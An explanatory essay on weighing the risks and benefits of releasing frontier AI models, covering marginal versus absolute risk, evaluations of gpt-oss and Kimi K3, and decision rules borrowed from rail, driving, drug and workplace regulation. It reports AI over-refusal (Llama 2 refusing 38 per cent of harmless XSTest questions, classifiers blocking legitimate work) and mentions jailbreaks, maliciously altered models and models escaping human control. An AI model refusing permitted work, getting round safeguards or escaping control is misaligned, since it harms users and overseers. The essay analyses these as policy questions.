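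Even with good information, the argument works only for some risks. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more dangerous together.

For accidents, the number of users matters more than whether another risky model exists. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations and has a billion conversations a year, it gives dangerous advice 1,000 times a year. If a second company with as many users lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total rises to 2,000, even though the second chatbot can do nothing that the first cannot. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one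 escapes is almost 2 per cent.

A competitor's weak safeguards are at most a reason to relax protections against misuse. A company that relaxes its protections for this reason should show why the people it is worried about would otherwise use the competitor's model.

### How small increases add up

Comparisons with the latest models can also hide a large rise in risk over several releases. Suppose criminals always use the most dangerous model available, and each of eight releases adds 10 per cent to the risk of the best earlier model. With the starting level set at 100, the total rises as follows:

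| Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 | 214 |

Each developer could truthfully report a 10 per cent increase, but by the end the risk is 2.14 times its original level. A rule limiting risk to 50 per cent above the starting level would have stopped the fifth release, while a rule allowing each model to add up to 15 per cent to the previous model's risk would have allowed them all.

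The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". An essay on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by taking smaller steps. One release that took the total from 100 to 214 would presumably alarm reviewers. The essay also notes that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent a month and more than triples in a year.

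In practice, increases in risk may not compound this regularly. A new model might add no risk, or help defenders enough to reduce the total risk. But nobody can tell whether this is happening if each report compares a model only with its immediate predecessors.

### Reporting both kinds of risk

One reply is that if an equally dangerous model is already available to download, withholding another one forfeits its benefits without making anyone safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists some benefits of models whose weights are public, such as letting organisations run them on their own computers when sensitive data must stay on site, and adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

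This is a good argument when the premise is true, but developers must measure benefits against the same baseline. If a similar model is already available, hospitals and small language communities can use it too, and the new release may add as little benefit as risk. If a developer measures risks against today's best model but benefits against a world without AI, almost any release will look worthwhile.

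The argument also works less well when several companies use it at once. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and its system has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The probability of catastrophe is about 89 per cent with three developers and 86 per cent with two. Each company could therefore say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points, even though the entire risk would disappear if all three stopped.

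Courts have dealt with similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same disease. Each mine owner could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference. In some jurisdictions, all five owners would still be liable.

The best remedy is to report absolute and marginal risk together. For the flaw-finding model, a developer could write: "We expect about 515 serious break-ins a year after general release, compared with 360 at the end of 2023. This release would account for 15 of them." Readers could then see both that the release adds little risk and that total risk has risen substantially since 2023.

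The developer can use the figure of 15 to choose between general release, early access and withholding the model. The total of 515 is more useful to governments and software companies deciding whether to repair flaws faster, and to regulators considering a limit on all developers. A single company can seldom lower the total by withholding one model, but others are unlikely to act on the total unless someone publishes it.

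Absolute estimates will often be rough. A developer that cannot give a number can at least say whether the model could carry out a particular attack by itself, and whether any model could have done so a year earlier.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most detailed comparison of this kind when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model as the public would receive it, along with versions altered to be as dangerous as possible, to find out what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with it. They gave more weight to marginal risk than OpenAI had for earlier releases because the company could do little once the weights were public.

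They compared gpt-oss with:

- three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking;
- o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights are not public;
- human experts, on some of the biology tests.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues found that, on most tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

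In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on the simulated computer networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. OpenAI had also judged that o3 was below "High", the capability level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

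The study has several strengths. It tested what attackers could turn gpt-oss into and used an absolute threshold as well as a comparison with other models. The researchers did not alter the competing open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be and overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. They also acknowledged that some results were too noisy to show which of two models was better, and that ease of use might affect risk in ways that test scores don't measure.

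Comparing gpt-oss with o3 can understate the risk that gpt-oss adds. OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and block their accounts, but it cannot do this for someone running gpt-oss on their own computer. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that rarely refuses requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version, but a real attacker would have to keep tricking it without OpenAI noticing.

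Outsiders also cannot check the absolute threshold. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. The undisclosed thresholds mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so its classification may have depended heavily on the fourth.

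OpenAI asked METR to review the methods, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The study does not measure benefits.

### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The models in OpenAI's study are now far behind the best open-weight ones, so the same comparison would give a very different baseline today. In July 2026, the British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the best models at cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20.

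Kimi K3 adds no new capability compared with those closed models, but it was more capable than other open-weight models. It scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws, while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 24 per cent. The closed models were tested without their usual safeguards, in versions the public cannot normally use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

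Its absolute capability was more worrying. It completed a full attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The British institute, quoted in The Decoder, said it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A year earlier, none of the models OpenAI tested had completed such an attack unaided, though OpenAI's study used different simulations, so the results are not directly comparable.

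Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a company that gives a powerful closed model only to software maintainers has about half a year before criminals can download a similarly capable model. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

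Some developers have responded by changing what they release or when. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened broader access online, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Moonshot removed cyber-related training data from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this cut the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, though the model still did better than its predecessor.

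Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule compares a release with other models, so it depends on which models define the frontier. If the frontier includes closed models that only vetted partners can use, Moonshot could give everyone the same capability without breaking its rule. A stricter version would compare each release with what the public can already use.

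Nobody can take back published weights, so the public baseline is very hard to lower. One careless release makes every later model of similar ability look harmless by comparison. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

### Comparative rules for trains and self-driving cars

Other industries have used comparative safety rules for much longer. European rail engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. If a city replaces its metro trains, for example, the new trains can have a slightly higher risk of door accidents as long as a lower risk of collisions makes up for it.

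GAMAB resembles the clauses that let AI companies compare themselves with competitors, but it has nearly the opposite effect. New trains usually replace old ones, so the old risk disappears, whereas a new AI model usually operates alongside its competitors, so its risk may be added to theirs. GAMAB also compares a new system with an accepted level of safety, so the standard rises as trains improve, while a competitor clause can lower the standard to that of the least careful company. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

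Automated driving has a similar rule called "positive risk balance". In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that governments should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Under this rule, a technology that could save lives doesn't have to be perfect, and the harm from continued human driving counts as a risk of not adopting it.

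Critics such as Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that a better average is not enough, partly because risk may shift from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 35 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 35. GAMAB has the same weakness if assessors look only at the overall figure. Koopman also objects that a good average would not excuse negligent driving by an automated car in a particular case, such as running a red light.

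The baseline also depends on which human drivers are counted. An average of all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic brakes. British law sets a higher standard, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

A positive balance is also hard to show before many cars are on the road. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. Injury crashes are more common, so companies such as Waymo can compare injury crash rates much sooner. Until there is enough evidence, a regulator has to base its approval on a forecast, and should limit the number of cars on the road while it tests that forecast.

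## Estimating benefits to the same standard as harms

Developers often describe benefits with claims such as "this model will make software more secure", which are too vague to weigh against an estimate of 15 extra break-ins a year. Others can check a claimed benefit only if developers state who gains, how much, compared with what, by when, and on what evidence.

### Turning a promise into an estimate

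*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, asks officials who will benefit, how many people that is, where they live and when they will see the benefit. It also separates outputs from outcomes. A new railway is an output, and better transport connections are an outcome. For AI it helps to add usage, which companies can count most easily and which proves least. Here is how the three differ for the flaw-finding model, again with invented figures:

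| Level | Claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 2,000 maintainers use the model every week | Whether it helps them |
| Output | They repair 3,000 serious flaws in a year | Whether criminals would have exploited those flaws |
| Outcome | Criminals carry out 40 fewer serious break-ins a year | How the developer knows |

To get from 3,000 repairs to 40 prevented break-ins, the developer has to subtract the repairs that would have happened anyway, which the Green Book calls "deadweight". Suppose maintainers would have repaired 2,000 of the flaws with their existing tools, leaving 1,000 extra repairs. If 4 per cent of those 1,000 flaws would each have led to a serious break-in, the model prevents 40. A developer who forgot the deadweight would claim 120. Writing out the steps also lets a reviewer who doubts the 4 per cent substitute another figure.

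Assessments also have to describe present practice fairly. The Green Book warns that overestimating the costs and risks of continuing as before makes any proposal look too attractive. It also says that officials appraising a railway's signalling system should not count the benefits of the whole railway. AI developers make a similar mistake when they justify releasing one model by pointing to the diseases that AI may eventually cure. They should credit the release only with benefits beyond those of the models people already have.

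The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to consider a randomised trial first. Because AI is delivered digitally, evaluators can often control who gets access and when. The developer of the flaw-finding model could choose 200 of 400 software projects at random for early access, then compare how many serious flaws remained open in each group after six months. Comparing the same projects before and after they got the model would provide much weaker evidence because, as *Quality in policy impact evaluation* points out, many other things could have caused the change.

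### AI in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial produced one of the best measurements of any AI system's benefits. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. The results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

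| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The 44 per cent cut in readings and the higher detection rate are outputs. Interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years, are closer to what patients care about. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and they did.

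"No worse, and possibly better" is therefore a fair summary of that result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* instead reported that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12 per cent. A developer could easily copy such a figure into a benefits section without noticing that it overstates the evidence.

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Earlier detection may still save lives, but the trial did not measure deaths. In *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert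 adds that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes and covered only one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

The benefit also depends on what AI is added to. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial with two others. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by about 14 per cent. In the third trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI left detection about the same. The review averages the three results but advises against using the average, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital should look for the trial whose comparison group matches its current practice.

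### Waymo and human drivers

Nobody can randomly assign a city's journeys to human or automated drivers, so evidence on driverless cars depends on a constructed benchmark. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. They had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, or 841 fewer over the whole distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

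Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It then made three main adjustments:

- It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, which excluded freeways.
- It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes.
- It raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police.

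The last of these helps Waymo and rests on a national estimate that may not fit each city, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures compare Waymo with present traffic rather than with a careful driver. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

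The averages do not seem to hide a shift of risk onto pedestrians, one of Koopman's worries about a positive risk balance. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The smallest clear improvement was a 48 per cent reduction in injury crashes involving front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its data and its peer-reviewed methods, so others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the reduction was 68 per cent overall but 35 per cent in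 San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

The IIHS check is not fully independent, because it relies on crash reports filed by the companies and on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other driverless car companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The number of crashes Waymo has prevented depends on how much human driving it replaced, as well as on crash rates. The figure of 841 assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every mile its cars covered. Some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, and the cars also travel empty between trips. If only half the miles replaced human driving of average risk, the number prevented would be about 330. It would be zero if the share were about 18 per cent, which seems unlikely for a taxi service, but a careful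 benefit claim would include an estimate of the share.

### General-purpose models

A screening system does one job, so researchers can specify the outcome they want before they start. A general-purpose model writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions, and no single trial can cover all of these uses. The best studies examine one kind of work at a time, or follow workers across many jobs using a cruder measure.

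Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond took the first approach in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A company gave an AI assistant to its customer-support agents in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more issues per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard took the second approach in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which linked surveys of Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the researchers detected no effect on their pay or hours.

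Self-reported time savings need particular care. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks that 16 experienced developers did on their own software projects. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, and afterwards still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. The 19 per cent figure is out of date because today's tools are far more capable than those of early 2025, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason not to rely on user surveys. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers did not want to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison group less representative.

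These studies leave out much of the evidence developers need to decide whether to release a model. They compare AI with no AI, whereas a developer needs to know what a new model adds to the last one. They mostly measure workers' output and provide little evidence on whether customers or the public are better off. The models they tested were also old by the time the results appeared.

A developer could deal with this by carefully estimating the benefits of the three or four uses it expects to matter most and listing the rest without numbers. Multiplying the average time saved by the number of users would be quicker, but it would treat every use as equally valuable and every saved minute as well spent.

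### Rare harms and common benefits

The worst harms from AI are rare or have never happened, so assessors must model them from capability tests, expert judgement and past incidents. Many of the claimed benefits would occur thousands of times a day, which should make them easier to measure, but developers often assert them without measuring them. A risk assessment may therefore contain a long, heavily qualified model of a catastrophe but only one confident paragraph about productivity.

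This can bias the decision in either direction. Readers may dismiss the harm as speculative because the document admits so much uncertainty about it, or dismiss the benefit because nobody has supported it. The two estimates may also not be comparable, because safety teams often use pessimistic assumptions on purpose, while a commercial team's forecast is more likely to be optimistic. Subtracting a worst-case harm from a best-case benefit gives a figure that means very little.

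Estimating benefits to the same standard as harms requires a central estimate and a range for each, over the same period and against the same baseline. Each estimate also needs a note on whether it comes from a trial, a non-randomised comparison, a model or someone's opinion. The methods can differ. Some harms, such as wrong answers to routine medical questions, are common enough to be counted directly, while some benefits, such as a cure for a disease, are as rare and uncertain as catastrophic harms and need the same kind of step-by-step modelling.

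### How far forecasts fall short

Forecasts for public investment have long been compared with results. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) assembled the largest dataset of such comparisons and found that estimates of both costs and benefits were inaccurate and biased. Rail projects delivered on average only 66 per cent of their forecast benefits, compared with 96 per cent for roads and a weighted average of 94 per cent across all project types. Cost estimates had larger errors. The two errors do not cancel, because higher costs and lower benefits both make a project worse than forecast.

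The record suggests checking whether a proposal is more like a road or a railway, but it does not justify cutting every benefit forecast by a third. An AI model with new abilities and no established users seems closer to the railway, though that is a guess. The true shortfalls may also be larger than the recorded ones, because projects that keep good records may be better run than most.

Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend reference-class forecasting as one correction. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, compares their results with their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast to match. Suppose earlier security tools led to between 30 and 90 per cent of the repairs their makers had promised, with a median of 60 per cent. The forecast that general release of the flaw-finding model would prevent 40 break-ins then falls to 24, with a range of 12 to 36. Since the release also enables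 15 break-ins, it probably still does more good than harm, but at the low end it enables three more break-ins than it prevents.

The British government has a similar rule. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias says that appraisers tend to be too optimistic and should adjust costs, benefits and durations using data from similar projects. It supplies standard percentages for costs and time, but not for benefits, so officials have to find those data themselves. AI developers also have to find their own data, and few have a public record to draw on. A company could build its own reference class within a few releases by publishing a benefit forecast with each one and reporting the actual benefits a year later.

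Comparison with past projects cannot correct for a forecaster who wants the project approved and chooses flattering comparisons. Flyvbjerg and Bester also recommend independent audits. For an AI release, someone who gains nothing from the launch could make a second estimate before seeing the company's. If the company expects 40 fewer break-ins and the outsider expects 10, the document should give both estimates and explain the difference.

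### Benefits lost to safeguards

Safeguards also reduce a model's benefits when they block legitimate work. A filter meant to stop attackers may also block a maintainer who needs to test whether a flaw is real. The developer should subtract that loss from the benefits of a release with safeguards, which requires measuring how often they block legitimate work.

The rate depends heavily on which requests the developer counts. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 250 harmless questions, including some that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the 250 outright. This shows how badly an early model could misread a question, but ordinary users seldom ask questions like these, so the figure is a poor guide to how often they met a refusal.

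In 2025 Anthropic tested its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and measured their effect on real traffic. In the company's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

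Such averages can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose a million conversations include 5,000 from biologists doing legitimate work. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals, and if all of them occurred in the biologists' conversations, the filter would block 76 per cent of those conversations. A developer should therefore report refusal rates separately for the professions that its safeguards are most likely to affect, and ideally ask some people in those professions to try the system before release.

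A refused user also doesn't always lose the full benefit of an answer. When Anthropic's Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, the user loses only the difference between the two answers. Someone refused by one company may get the same help from a competitor, or from a colleague an hour later. But if the developer assumes that honest users can easily go elsewhere, it has to consider whether criminals can too. If they can, the safeguard also prevents less harm.

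## Weighing the options against each other

Once a developer has estimated the benefits and harms of each option, it needs a rule for choosing an option. Regulators and analysts use several rules, which can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

### Five options for one model

In this invented example, a developer has a new general-purpose model and has narrowed its options to five. Its analysts estimate each option's effects over one year, compared with keeping the current model in use. Dollar amounts are in millions. Ordinary harm includes fraud and small break-ins, and the catastrophe is a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage.

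| Option | Benefit | Ordinary harm | Chance of catastrophe | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Vetted users only | 300 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 270 |
| C. General release with safeguards | 900 | 150 | 5 in 100,000 | 700 |
| D. General release without safeguards | 1,000 | 250 | 40 in 100,000 | 350 |
| E. Six months' delay, then stronger safeguards | 450 | 60 | 1 in 100,000 | 380 |

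To find C's net value, the analysts multiply $1 trillion by 5 in 100,000, which gives an expected loss of $50 million. They subtract this and the $150 million of ordinary harm from the $900 million benefit, leaving $700 million.

A developer that looked only at harm would choose A, and one that looked only at benefits would choose D. C has the highest net value. A developer that first ruled out any option with more than a 2 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would eliminate C and D, leaving E as the best option. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still choose four different options, depending on which rule they use.

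### Expected-value cost-benefit analysis

The last column of the table is a small cost-benefit analysis. Analysts express every effect in one unit, usually money, multiply uncertain effects by their probability, and choose the option with the highest total. This makes the trade-offs explicit. Removing the safeguards from C, for example, would add $100 million of benefit, but also $100 million of ordinary harm and $350 million of expected catastrophic loss.

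Weighing the options also requires putting a monetary value on preventing a death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used a benchmark of about £1 million per death prevented. HSE thought higher values were appropriate for risks that people particularly dread.

The most serious objection is that this rule puts no upper limit on risk. If C's benefits were $10 billion, the rule would rank C above no release even if C carried almost a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year. HSE believed that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when there is high uncertainty, effects on public goods or harms that can't be quantified, all of which matter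 a great deal for frontier AI.

### A fixed limit applied before benefits

Fixed limits rest on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Above the limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE set the limit for yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk for the sake of society as a whole. For an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site, the limit was 1 in 5,000 a year.

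The last of these comes from a judgment about a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, not from a formula. Parliament discussed the danger the plants posed, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

In practice, decisions seldom depend on these limits. British construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 risk of death at work in 1999/2000, about a twentieth of the limit. Public concern can also lead regulators to act on risks well below a limit. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

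Critics of fixed limits say that assessors tend to compare unrealistic worst-case estimates with the limits, so people pay too much for small gains in safety. A limit can be expensive even when the estimates are sound. In the example, the limit reduces expected net value by $320 million, the difference between C and E. The table also gives no reason for setting the limit at 2 in 100,000 instead of 6 in 100,000.

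Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't solve this. Suppose the $1 trillion catastrophe represents 100,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. Scaling HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion would give a limit of 1 in 10 million a year. Every release in the table would fail, B and E by a factor of 100. But HSE intended its figure only for major industrial sites. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) likewise explains in a guide to nuclear risk that hazards differ between industries and that people accept some more readily than others.

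### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators combine fixed limits with weighing. When a risk falls between the upper limit and a yearly chance of death of about one in a million, people tolerate it for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The operator may leave out a further safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it would take is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove, in the court wording quoted by HSE. The test therefore favours safety, and these burdens count for less as the risk grows. If a safeguard moves risk onto other people, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to subtract that added risk from the safeguard's benefits. Under the same rule, a developer that restricted its model would have to subtract from the restriction's benefits any break-ins that software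 makers suffered because they had lost access.

The weak point of this test is that "gross" is vague. UKOPA (2025), guidance from an association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE insists on gross disproportion without defining it and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. AI developers have few comparable cases to look at. The definition can decide the outcome. In the example, moving from C to B would give up $600 million of benefit to avoid $170 million of expected harm, so the cost is about 3.5 times the improvement. The developer may go ahead with general release if "gross" means more than three times, but must restrict the model to vetted users if it means more than five times.

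HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors in June 2025, but did not intend to change the principles of the wider framework.

### The US drug regulator's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly weighs benefits and risks in words. Under its structured benefit-risk framework, reviewers fill in a table with four rows:

- how serious the patient's condition is;
- what other treatments exist;
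- what benefit the drug brings;
- what risks it carries, and how well measures such as warnings or restricted prescribing can control them.

For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. Finally, they judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

An FDA decision that predates this format shows why the rows other than risk matter. In 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, suspended sales after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA let the drug return in 2006 under a programme that controlled who could prescribe and receive it. The drug was as hazardous as before, but some patients had no other treatment that worked well for them.

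An AI developer could use the same four rows. For the flaw-finding model, the rows would cover the damage software flaws do now, the tools maintainers already have, the evidence that the model helps, and the risks that remain after safeguards. The framework works well when only some of the evidence is numerical.

The FDA's framework has no formula for weighing benefits against risks, so two careful reviewers can agree on every row and reach opposite conclusions. Readers also cannot tell how much smaller the benefit would have to be to change the decision. The FDA designed the framework for products whose benefits and side effects mostly fall on the same patient, while the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

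### Scoring on several criteria

In multi-criteria decision analysis, analysts score every option on several criteria, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. The method suits effects that people don't want to price, such as a loss of privacy. The best objection to it is that the choice of weights and scales can determine the result without anyone noticing.

Suppose the analysts in the example give the best option on each criterion 100 points and the worst 0, and weight benefit, ordinary harm and catastrophe equally. C scores 90, 40 and 87.5. Its average is 72.5, less than one point behind B, which has the highest average.

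Now suppose they delete D, which nobody was going to choose. C becomes the worst remaining option for both kinds of harm, and its average falls to 33, the lowest of the four. C is as dangerous as before, but D had stretched the scale and made C's risks look small. A developer could exploit this by adding a reckless option to its list.

Analysts can fix the scales before they know the options and tie each weight to a definite change. For example, they could ask how much benefit would justify an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. This question is harder to answer than "How important is safety?", but people who disagree will at least know what they disagree about.

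### How wrong the estimates would have to be

Readers will dispute some of the estimates whatever rule the developer uses. A break-even value, the value of an estimate at which the preferred option changes, shows whether the dispute matters.

C's expected value is $320 million higher than E's. Each additional 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe lowers it by $10 million, so C's chance would have to rise by 32 in 100,000, from 5 to 37, before the two options were equal. Someone who puts C's chance at 10 in 100,000 and someone who puts it at 30 should therefore both choose C if they accept the other estimates and the expected-value rule.

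The table gives the main break-even values for that rule.

| Estimate that changes | Break-even value | Best option beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| C's chance of catastrophe only | 37 in 100,000 | E |
| Every option's chance of catastrophe | 9 times the estimate | E |
| | 39 times the estimate | A |
| All benefits | About 29% of the estimate | E |
| | About 27% of the estimate | B |
| | 10% of the estimate | A |

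The choice of C is fairly robust to overestimated benefits. C would remain the best option even if benefits fell as far short as they did for the average rail project in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, which delivered 66 per cent of its forecast benefits. A ninefold error in the estimated chance of catastrophe is much easier to imagine than a shortfall in benefits large enough to change the choice.

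Developers should also test combinations of errors. C would still come out ahead if benefits were half the estimate, or if every chance of catastrophe were four times higher. If both were true, C would be worth $100 million, less than E at $125 million.

### When probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 100

No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends asking experts for a most likely value and a range for each step in a harmful scenario. Analysts then run many simulations with different values from those ranges to get a range for the total risk. For a catastrophe, that range could easily run from a tenth of the central estimate to 100 times it.

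The next table recalculates the options' net values, in millions of dollars, with every chance of catastrophe multiplied by the same factor.

| Option | One-tenth | As estimated | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 279 | 270 | 180 | −720 |
| C | 745 | 700 | 250 | −4,250 |
| D | 710 | 350 | −3,250 | −39,250 |
| E | 389 | 380 | 290 | −610 |

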